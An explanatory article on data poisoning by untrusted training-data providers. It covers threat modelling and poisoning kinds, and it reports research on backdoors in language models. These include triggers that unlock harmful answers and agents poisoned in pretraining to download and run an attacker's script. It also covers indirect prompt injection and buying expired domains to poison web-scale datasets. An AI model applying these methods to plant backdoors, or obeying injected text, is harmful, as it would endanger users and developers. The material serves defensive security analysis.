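# Data Poisoning by Untrusted Training-Data Providers: Recognising Exposure from a System's Architecture

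## How training data reaches a model and who can change it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects many thousands of messages, each labelled as spam or ordinary mail, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its guesses match the labels. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn in a broadly similar way from far more text. No developer could write that much alone, so most of it comes from other people.

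*Data poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. An annotator who accidentally mislabels a hundred photographs may do real damage, but this isn't poisoning because it isn't deliberate. Models take their decision logic from data, so control over the data brings some control over the logic, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

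A *provider* is anyone outside the developer's control who can add, change or label training data. Providers include companies that sell datasets, freelancers who label pictures, owners of websites that the developer copied without contacting them, and users who click a thumbs-down button.

### From a web page to a training set

Suppose an electrician keeps a web page on how to fit a dimmer switch. The electrician can change the page at any time. So can the company that hosts the site, anyone who steals the password, and whoever buys the domain name if the electrician forgets to renew it.

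Collection begins when a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, reaches a page. Some developers run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models says that the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, does not visit pages that require a login. Another common source is Common Crawl, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a non-profit snapshot of billions of web pages.

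Developers then clean the collected text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized language model, describes how Common Crawl pages were processed for that model. A text extractor kept the main article and discarded menus and leftover page code. Rules removed pages that looked low-quality or repetitive, and a classifier removed material that the developers' content policy forbade. Deduplication removed redundant copies. Finally, two models filtered for quality where fixed rules were too crude. The model was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.

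If the electrician's page is decently written, it should pass these steps even if somebody has swapped two wires in the instructions. This is because the steps select for readable, varied and permissible text, and dangerous wiring advice can meet all three criteria.

By now the page is a few hundred words in an enormous collection of plain text. Tracing those words to their source depends on *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from, who handled it and what was done to it. NSA and its partner agencies recommend keeping that record in a cryptographically signed database that only accepts additions, so that no single party can change past entries unnoticed.

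Anyone who can write to the stored collection, which is often on another company's machines, can also alter the text after all the filters have run. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security design reviews, therefore requires reviewers to examine the data stores and the systems that host them.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and preference data

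The page first reaches a model in *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Developers turn to the open web because this stage needs so much data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion adjustable numbers would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. It points out that using so much text from so many sources gives attackers many places to insert material.

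*Fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. People write and label these examples. A contractor might use the electrician's page to write a sample answer about dimmer switches, and the same advice would then reach the model a second time, in a far smaller and more carefully chosen set.

After that, many developers use *preference data*, pairs of answers marked to show which is better. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues reproduce from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, these marks train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so an annotator's false mark reaches the assistant only through the reward model.

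A current frontier model draws on all of these routes. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generated) as sources. It also uses workers from data work platforms to select preferences and test its models. A single preference label can therefore involve two providers, the worker who made the choice and the platform that passed it on.

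Some developers also outsource the training. *Attack Scenarios*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, treats this as a separate scenario, in which the customer supplies a dataset and an outside company returns a finished model. A dishonest contractor can tamper with the data during this process. The chapter suggests checking the returned model's accuracy on a separate test set, which would expose crude damage. This check is much less effective against a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain that feature.

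### Malicious providers and breached ones

Marshall and colleagues give an example from the oil market. A company scrapes a well-known and trusted website for data on oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at an agreed price on a later date, and trains its models on them. An attacker then breaks into the website by SQL injection, a technique that inserts database commands through an input field, and can now change the data at will. The company's scraper keeps fetching the same address and receives a table in the usual format, with numbers that look like oil prices.

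Now suppose that the website's owner, rather than an intruder, altered the numbers to profit from a bet on oil. The file the company downloads could be identical in both cases. Training uses only the file, so the motive for altering it doesn't affect the model. Because the data came from the website both times, the connection may be encrypted and the address correct. Those safeguards confirm only where the data came from.

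An honest owner who discovers the break-in will probably want to warn customers, if a channel exists, and may hold clean copies from before the attack, whereas a malicious owner will give no warning and may never have had a clean copy. Vetting also works less well against break-ins, because checking a supplier's ownership and reputation reveals little about whether its web server is up to date. The Atlantic Council's advice to "Know Your Supplier", in *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), helps against breaches only if it covers the supplier's security, though the think tank also calls for mapping each part of the data supply chain to established cybersecurity practice. Marshall and colleagues go further and tell reviewers to assume that both the data and the provider are already compromised.

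Even an honest company that holds AI data can be breached. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Gil (2026), in *Hugging Face*, reported that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the platform's data-processing pipeline and let the attacker run code on a server. The dataset was not poison in the sense used here, because the attack targeted the pipeline's software and did not require a model to train on the data.

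Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second breach, intruders attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines, crossed from there to the machines, and gained access to datasets and billing records. This was theft, and copying a dataset takes less access than altering one, but the breach shows that Fireworks's customers depended on the security of a cloud company they may never have dealt with.

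### Drawing the system

Security analysts look for such dependencies by drawing a *data-flow diagram*, which shows a system's sources, stores and processes and the data that move between them. On it they mark each *trust boundary*, a point where data pass from parties the developer does not control to parts of the system the developer does control.

The oil company's diagram has three arrows: from the website to the scraper, from the scraper to a price store, and from the store to the training job. The website supplies the prices, so the trust boundary crosses the first arrow. This boundary is easy to miss because the company owns everything after it, and the prices on its disk feel like its own data.

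Such drawings can also show what a system lacks. The Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers threat modelling, uses diagrams to compare the ways training data reach a model. One diagram shows Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users. The blog concedes that this diagram is probably inaccurate in detail, since Microsoft did not retrain a full model at every incoming message. But the diagram shows the important omission, which is that no process checks the quality of the data between Twitter and the model.

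### A working test for exposure

An analyst with a diagram can examine each arrow that crosses a trust boundary and ask:

1. Can someone outside the developer's control change the data?
2. Do the data reach a training step?
3. Would any check independent of that provider catch the change?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, the system has an *exposure* to that provider. An exposure is a condition of the design and does not imply that anybody has attacked. How much an attacker would have to change depends on the kind of attack.

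The independence in the third question is easy to misjudge. Suppose a developer downloads a dataset and computes its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. If the hash matches the one on the publisher's site, the file was not damaged during the download. But the hashes would also match if the publisher had poisoned the file before computing the hash, because the publisher controlled both. A hash can still be a good check on someone else. Some curators publish datasets as lists of web addresses, and the NSA and its partners advise them to attach a hash of the content at each address so that downloaders can discard anything that has since changed. That check is independent of the website owners but not of the curator.

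Hashes don't help the oil company, since its data are supposed to change every day. It could compare the website's prices with separate figures from the exchange where the contracts trade. An attacker would then have to corrupt both sources, or keep the changes too small for the comparison to detect.

A small email company that retrains its spam filter every night on customers' clicks on "report spam" and "not spam" lets outsiders label its training data, because anyone can open an account and click. If no employee reviews even a sample of the clicks before the filter trains on them, an analyst can conclude that the filter is exposed through its users without having seen a dishonest click. Marshall and colleagues mention a similar attack on malware detection, in which people submit legitimate antivirus software as malware so that the detector learns to block it.

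A water company, by contrast, trains a leak detector on pressure readings from sensors that its own engineers installed. The engineers label past leaks from repair records and keep everything on a server in their own building. Nobody outside the company can change the data, so the first answer is no and the system is not exposed in this sense, although a disgruntled employee could still do harm. If the company moves its data to a rented cloud database, the answer becomes yes, because the host's staff or an intruder in the host's systems could rewrite the readings. The analyst then has to find out whether the company keeps a separate copy for comparison.

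### Training data and text read at answer time

The second question needs the most care with language models, because they take in a great deal of text without learning from it. When a customer asks a question, a support chatbot may look up the relevant pages of a supplier's manual and give them to the model to answer from. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who alters the manual can make the chatbot give wrong answers, but this does not change the numbers inside the model. Once the supplier restores the manual, the next answer can be right again. If the model was trained on the altered manual, restoring it does not undo the poisoning. The developer has to find the bad data, exclude it and retrain the model.

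*Prompt injection* is possible, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so text that should only be data can work as a command. A user can type such a command, or an attacker can plant it in a document that the model will read later, which is indirect prompt injection. A hidden line in the manual that tells the chatbot to send the customer's details elsewhere is an indirect injection, whereas a wrong voltage is simple tampering. Vassilev and colleagues sort the attacks by what the attacker controls. In poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data, and in indirect injection, a resource that the model reads while it is running.

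A supplier who could affect only individual answers through retrieved documents becomes a provider of training data once somebody trains on the logs. A saved support conversation can contain the customer's question, the retrieved pages and the chatbot's answer. If the developer later picks well-rated conversations for fine-tuning, the altered manual enters the training set. Removing the retrieved pages from the logs solves only part of the problem, because the answers that the model drew from them remain. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, calls corrupting a model through its data sources, or through feedback to a continuously trained system, a "Water Table Attack" because the damage spreads to other users. NSA and its partners want new data and user feedback handled to the same security standards as the original training data. On the data-flow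 diagram, training on logs adds one arrow from the log store back to the training job, and a developer may add it long after the first security review.

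## Kinds of poisoning and how much data each needs

What an exposed provider can do to a model depends on which parts of the training data it can write. At the email company that retrains its spam filter on customers' clicks, senders write the messages and customers label them by clicking "report spam". Anyone who opens an account and sends mail to it can do both.

The senders work under what the current NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) calls a *label limit*: they control training inputs but not the labels on them. The taxonomy sorts poisoning by its effect on the model. Availability poisoning damages the model indiscriminately, targeted poisoning produces errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning plants a backdoor that is activated by an input feature called the trigger. A fourth kind, model poisoning, involves changing the model's parameters directly, but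 a data provider doesn't have that access. For language models, it helps to separate out one more effect, a shift in what the model asserts or prefers, which the taxonomy does not list as its own class.

An attacker can pursue these goals through *label flipping*, which means giving examples wrong labels, or through *clean-label poisoning*, which means keeping every label correct and working only through the inputs.

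### Indiscriminate damage

A customer who wants to make the spam filter useless can click "report spam" on invoices, newsletters and personal mail. The filter then starts to block mail that people want. Honest customers' clicks on similar messages counteract the false reports. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may need to flip the labels on a large percentage of the data to ruin a model.

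A sender can do similar damage without changing any labels. The taxonomy describes an attack, published by Nelson and colleagues in 2008, in which the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. Customers correctly mark it as spam, so rechecking the labels would reveal no mistakes. The filter then learns to treat those ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate messages that contain them.

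Testers can usually see this kind of damage, because accuracy falls on ordinary inputs, but they need test data that the provider didn't influence. If the email company sets aside a tenth of its customers' clicks for testing, the false clicks end up in the test set too, and a filter that has learned to block invoices is marked correct for blocking them. Testing also reveals the damage only after the company has paid for the training.

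### Targeted errors

An attacker may have a single narrow goal, for example getting the filter to let through a particular kind of fake bank letter. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by marking several such letters "not spam". The filter then learns the wrong answer for those letters but still sorts other mail correctly. Because this is so easy, researchers have mostly studied targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where the attacker cannot mislabel examples.

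One poisoning method for images exploits how a classifier represents them. The classifier turns each picture into a list of internal numbers, called features, and pictures with similar features tend to get the same label. An attacker who wants the classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a cat for a dog alters some dog pictures, too slightly for people to notice, so that their features come close to those of the cat photograph. A labeller sees dogs and labels them correctly. During training, the classifier learns to associate features like these with the label "dog", so it tends to give the cat photograph that label too.

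Attackers can also target a whole group of inputs that share characteristics, such as the records of customers in one region. Vassilev and colleagues report that the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the group's size. They also cite an impossibility result about such attacks, and call targeted poisoning in general notoriously hard to defend against.

In at least one real case of data poisoning, somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, so that the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal would misclassify that family.

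Average accuracy is almost useless for detecting poisoning aimed at a single input or a group, because a model that gets one photograph in a million wrong still has an excellent score. A tester may detect an attack on a group by breaking the results down by group, if the test set contains enough of its members. To detect an attack on a single input, the tester would have to guess which input the attacker chose.

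### Backdoors

In 2017 Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor poisoning attack, called BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. In the training data, the patch predicted that class perfectly, so the classifier learned the connection. It then assigned that class to any image with the patch and classified other images normally.

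An attacker can also create a backdoor with correctly labelled examples, by adding the patch only to images that already belong to the chosen class. This typically takes more poisoned examples, probably because the classifier can already recognise those images without the patch, so learning the patch reduces its training error less.

Besides patches and odd strings of characters, triggers can be everyday objects such as sunglasses and earrings, which have been used against face recognition. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists subtler candidates for language models, including a combination of ordinary terms, a date, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. There are far too many possible combinations to test them all. Testing the model in a chat window also doesn't establish how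 it will behave in a different system with other tools and documents.

The behaviour a trigger sets off also varies. Vassilev and colleagues mention a word or phrase that makes an assistant comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and triggers that make code assistants suggest insecure code. In both cases, the model appears to work normally to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

### Shifts in belief or preference

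Suppose a manufacturer of dimmer switches fills forums and product pages with the false claim that its switches suit every kind of lamp. A language model that learns this claim may repeat it to anyone who asks about dimmers, without a secret trigger. To poison a model this way, a provider has to write text that the model learns from or judge which answers it should learn to prefer.

Researchers have produced shifts like this with few examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned the instruction-and-answer examples used to fine-tune the language model T5. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative.

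A provider of preference data can shift a model's opinions even more directly, because its marks are already opinions. An annotator who always prefers the answer that praises one brand teaches the reward model to score such praise highly, and the assistant then learns to give it. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the marked pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a DPO attack meant to make a model answer negatively whenever a prompt concerned AI. The paper measures success by the share of negative answers to AI-related prompts that the model had not seen in training. The result could be described as either a shift in opinion or a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. Users bring up the topic themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger once the model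 is in use.

Anyone who asks about the subject can see the changed answers, but they are fluent and may look like a legitimate view. To recognise them, a tester needs something independent to compare them with, such as the manufacturer's safety data or answers from an earlier version of the model.

### From access to possible attacks

The table shows whether a provider could cause each of these effects, depending on what it can write. A "yes" means the access is sufficient in principle, regardless of how many examples the attack would take.

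| What the provider can write | Indiscriminate damage | Targeted errors | Backdoor | Shift in belief or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Yes, by flipping many labels | Yes, by flipping labels on chosen examples | Only if some inputs already contain a usable trigger | Yes, where the label is a judgement, such as a rating |
| Inputs only, which someone else labels | Yes, as with the padded spam | Yes, with specially altered inputs | Yes, typically with more examples | Little, since someone else supplies the answers |
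| Whole examples, including web pages and question-and-answer pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference marks on other people's answers | Yes, by marking many pairs the wrong way round | Yes, on chosen subjects | Only if some prompts already contain a usable trigger | Yes |

The entries for backdoors depend on small details of the job. Someone who labels photographs can't add a patch to them, but can consistently mislabel the ones that happen to show sunglasses. An annotator who writes prompts as well as marking the answers can put a trigger in the prompt, and so belongs in the row for whole examples. An analyst should therefore ask to see the annotation form.

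### Share of the data or number of examples

The *poison rate* is poisoned data as a share of all training data, and it depends on the unit counted, such as tokens or documents. In the experiments of *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a script adds poison in proportion to the clean tokens, so one poisoned token per hundred clean ones gives a rate of 1/101, or 0.99%. The rate in documents could be quite different if the poisoned documents were unusually long or short.

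Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the data. If the percentage is what matters, larger models are naturally better protected, because they train on more data and the attacker has to write more documents. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). A model with 600 million parameters would then train on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 12 million tokens, or about 7,100 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents.

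Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model and its dataset. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

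The simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and switched to random tokens after the phrase. To measure success, the researchers gave the trained models 300 prompts with and without the phrase and compared the *perplexity* of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, so random text scores very high. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

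The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it failed with 100. The researchers tested no number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. After the same number of poisoned documents, small and large models had learned the backdoor to about the same degree, although the large models had by then read far more clean text. This pattern was most consistent in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

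The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The result was the same for both models, although the poisoned share of the training data differed by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues suggest why dilution makes so little difference. Larger models are trained on more clean data, but they also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects may roughly cancel. Clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, which probably helps the attacker, since another billion ordinary documents would give the model almost no examples from which to unlearn its response to the trigger.

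The researchers then checked whether the result depended on the gibberish or on how they had mixed the data. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples again had similar attack success rates. Packing many poisoned examples into the same *batch*, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment, made the poison somewhat less efficient. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. But in a real attack on web text, poisoned documents would rarely land in the same batch.

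They also ran one poisoned Pythia model through eight standard tests of language and reasoning. It scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each test.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a provider can more easily hold a noticeable share of one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. When the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack success rate hardly changed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

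Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service produced the same pattern. In the attack that taught the model to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

To describe the weak effect of dataset size, the researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, with n as the size of the dataset and β as the number of poisoned examples:

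attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

To keep the success rate the same as n grows, 0.86^β multiplied by the logarithm of n has to stay constant. When the dataset grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the logarithm grows by a factor of 5/3, so 0.86^β must shrink to 3/5 of its former value. The attacker therefore needs ln(3/5) / ln(0.86), or about 3.4, more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points and that this one may not hold outside the range they tested, so it is best read as a summary of their data.

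The developer's settings had a larger effect. The learning rate controls how strongly each example changes the model. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, lowering it from 16 times the service's base value to the base value itself raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The backdoor also almost disappeared when all the poisoned examples came first and enough clean ones followed. Few developers would know to arrange their data that way, because they don't know which examples are poisoned.

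A tester would have had little evidence that one of the Llama models was poisoned. Of the 1,000 examples it was trained on, 100 were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused them when the trigger was absent. Its accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75%, but this would not have revealed the poison, because a copy fine-tuned without any poison fell further, to 50%. Part of the drop came from the fine-tuning data, which contained no multiple-choice questions, so the models had trouble answering with a letter.

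### Why a small share is no evidence of safety

A provider who supplies only a thousandth of the data could still do a lot of harm. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, more than 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. The provider could poison a tiny part of its contribution and leave the rest clean.

The developer's problem gets worse as datasets grow. JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, and 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000002% of that. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would work on a model like that. But if the number needed stays nearly constant, no limit on a provider's share of the data could be set low enough to exclude them. More data also usually means more providers, any of whom could supply the poisoned documents.

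An analyst should ask how many documents or examples a provider can get into the training set. A data vendor may be able to insert millions. Someone who can only comment on other people's websites needs more effort, since most attempts will not make it into the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) takes 250 documents as the goal and estimates that such an attacker would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and a million pages.

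Poisoned data does less indiscriminate damage when it is a small share of the training set, because honest labels outnumber the false ones. A small share may also help protect against false beliefs about well-covered subjects. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, but it includes many true documents about aspirin that could counteract a false claim about the drug. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so whether planting a false belief depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number is still an open question. In either case, it would be easier to plant a false claim about an obscure product that only a dozen web pages discuss.

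### How far the number 250 carries over

The number applies to one kind of backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish or switch languages. These behaviours are easy to teach and measure, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data. The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models.

Later experiments confirm that the requirement varies. *SilentCall* (2026) examines backdoors that make an agent (a language model that can operate software tools) secretly call a tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the boundary, success depended on the random seed and did not show in the training loss, the error figure developers watch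 during training. As in Souly's experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, though here the clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples.

Clean data had one effect in these runs, which was to help the attacker hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With too little clean data, the models also misbehaved in ordinary use, where somebody might notice.

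How poisoned examples reach a model can matter even more than how many there are. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* covers backdoors planted through benchmarks, the shared tests developers use to compare models. On a task of classifying the mood of tweets, 100 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of at least 99% in some scenarios, while 200 gave a rate below 8% in others. So an analyst can't treat 250 or 750 examples as a threshold below which a provider is harmless. The results support only the weaker and more useful conclusion that adding clean data from elsewhere does little to raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs.

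In the experiments on the number of poisoned examples, researchers planted a backdoor under controlled conditions and measured it. None of this is evidence that anyone has poisoned a released model in this way. Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks on four levels and separates such controlled experiments from confirmed incidents outside the laboratory.

### Whether a pretraining backdoor survives later training

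Pretraining attacks would matter little if fine-tuning and later training stages removed the effects of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether realistic later training does this.

They did run a small simulation of safety training. German answers stood in for bad behaviour, so they trained poisoned models on examples of German questions with English answers. On a GPT-3.5-turbo model with a backdoor from fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. On the poisoned Pythia model, this training reduced it almost to zero. These results are encouraging, but the training countered exactly the behaviour the attacker had taught, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to counter.

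Earlier results disagreed on whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning and preference training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found backdoors that persisted through safety training, especially in larger models, but these had been planted by fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

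Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents that turn requests into commands for a computer's terminal. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. All later training data was clean. They fine-tuned the models on well over 100,000 examples of terminal commands, general instructions and safe answers, then used DPO on about 9,400 preference pairs about safety, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, where a program could check whether the model's command worked.

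The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time without access to the model. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally when someone at that company used the agent.

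With the file-path trigger, an attacker needs to control only the training data, because the victim supplies the trigger in an ordinary request. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as also requiring control of the model's inputs in use. An analyst can't rule out this kind of backdoor just because outsiders can't reach the deployed system.

The table gives attack success after each stage for the more effective of two kinds of poison. The agent tried each prompt 32 times. The main figure is the percentage of prompts on which at least one try produced the malicious command, and the figure in brackets is the percentage of all tries that did. All figures are averages over three seeds.

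| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2 (3.8) | 92.0 (48.7) | 91.3 (48.3) | 92.7 (50.9) |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9 (0.1) | 55.9 (14.1) | 56.0 (13.6) | 51.9 (10.9) |
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0 (0.3) | 14.2 (0.7) | 15.4 (0.8) | 13.1 (0.7) |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4 (0.0) | 13.1 (2.2) | 13.8 (2.3) | 10.5 (1.8) |
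| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1 (0.0) | 6.8 (0.8) | 6.9 (0.8) | 4.0 (0.4) |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4 (0.0) | 3.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.3) | 2.1 (0.1) |

The best-known figure from this study, 92.7%, is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 tries succeeds. The success rate on a single try is 50.9%. Hu and colleagues defend the more generous measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems fair for judging the danger to a company whose staff use the agent all day, but the single-try figure is safer for comparison with other experiments.

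After pretraining alone, the model rarely produced the malicious command, because it hadn't learned the format in which it would receive requests and give commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and it then acted on what it had learned from the poison far more often. A developer who tested the model for backdoors only between pretraining and fine-tuning would probably have concluded too early that it was safe.

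Later tests on ordinary inputs would not have revealed the poisoning either. The poisoned models never gave the malicious command on a standard set of terminal tasks, whether tested after fine-tuning or after any later stage. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The table covers documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitated conversations with an agent, but these were much less effective. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, they reached 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the prose documents. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training easily overwrites an imitated response but leaves a learned "fact" in place. If so, the backdoor is close to a shift in belief, and a filter that removes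 chat transcripts from web text would miss the more dangerous documents.

### What the agentic study adds on numbers

The main runs set the poison rate at 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents judging by the study's smaller runs. All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the rate and the number of poisoned documents were the same for each. Attack success rose with model size, which suggests that larger models are more susceptible to the same poison. This fits the earlier results, but these runs don't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

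Hu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers of documents, with one seed each. With 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0% after every later stage, for all the model sizes and triggers they tested. With 2,500, it was never above 1.4% at the end of training, even counting 32 tries. These counts are not directly comparable with the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, because those documents were longer. The documents Hu and colleagues used had about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them held some 500,000 tokens, about as much text as the 250 longer ones. The tests also differed, since the gibberish backdoor did not have to survive later training.

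With 50,000 documents, the results were erratic. For the rare-string trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a dataset of a different size. The middle model did better with 50,000 documents than its counterparts did on average with 500,000. Single runs vary too much to show how the data requirement grows for a backdoor that has to survive later training. Finding out would require many more runs on larger models.

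Hu and colleagues also leave open what would happen with a frontier-sized model, or if training included a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, as many developers' training now does. Their malicious command varied only slightly. It is still unknown whether pretraining poison could plant something more flexible, such as a habit of writing subtly insecure code tailored to each project.

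## Text and images collected from the open web

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider has to get it there through a public page, usually without knowing which pages a developer will copy. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that a vast literature had assumed attackers could do this. They described two kinds of dataset whose pages anyone can look up in advance, so an outsider doesn't have to guess.

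### Datasets published as lists of addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption, and developers download the pictures from the original websites. Curators don't publish the images themselves because the files would fill hundreds of terabytes and some of the pictures are private or under copyright. One such dataset, LAION-5B, lists five billion addresses.

Suppose a list includes a photograph from the electrician's page with the caption "dimmer switch". The electrician forgets to renew the domain name and somebody else buys it. The new owner can put any picture at the old address, and every developer who downloads the dataset from then on gets that picture. The new owner can't change the caption "dimmer switch", because it is in the curator's list. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the curator and the developer see different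 content at the same address.

In 2022, researchers measured how much of ten image datasets, each distributed as a list of web addresses, an attacker could control by buying expired domains. These domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, and the share was highest in the oldest dataset, a collection of faces from 2010. New datasets were also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

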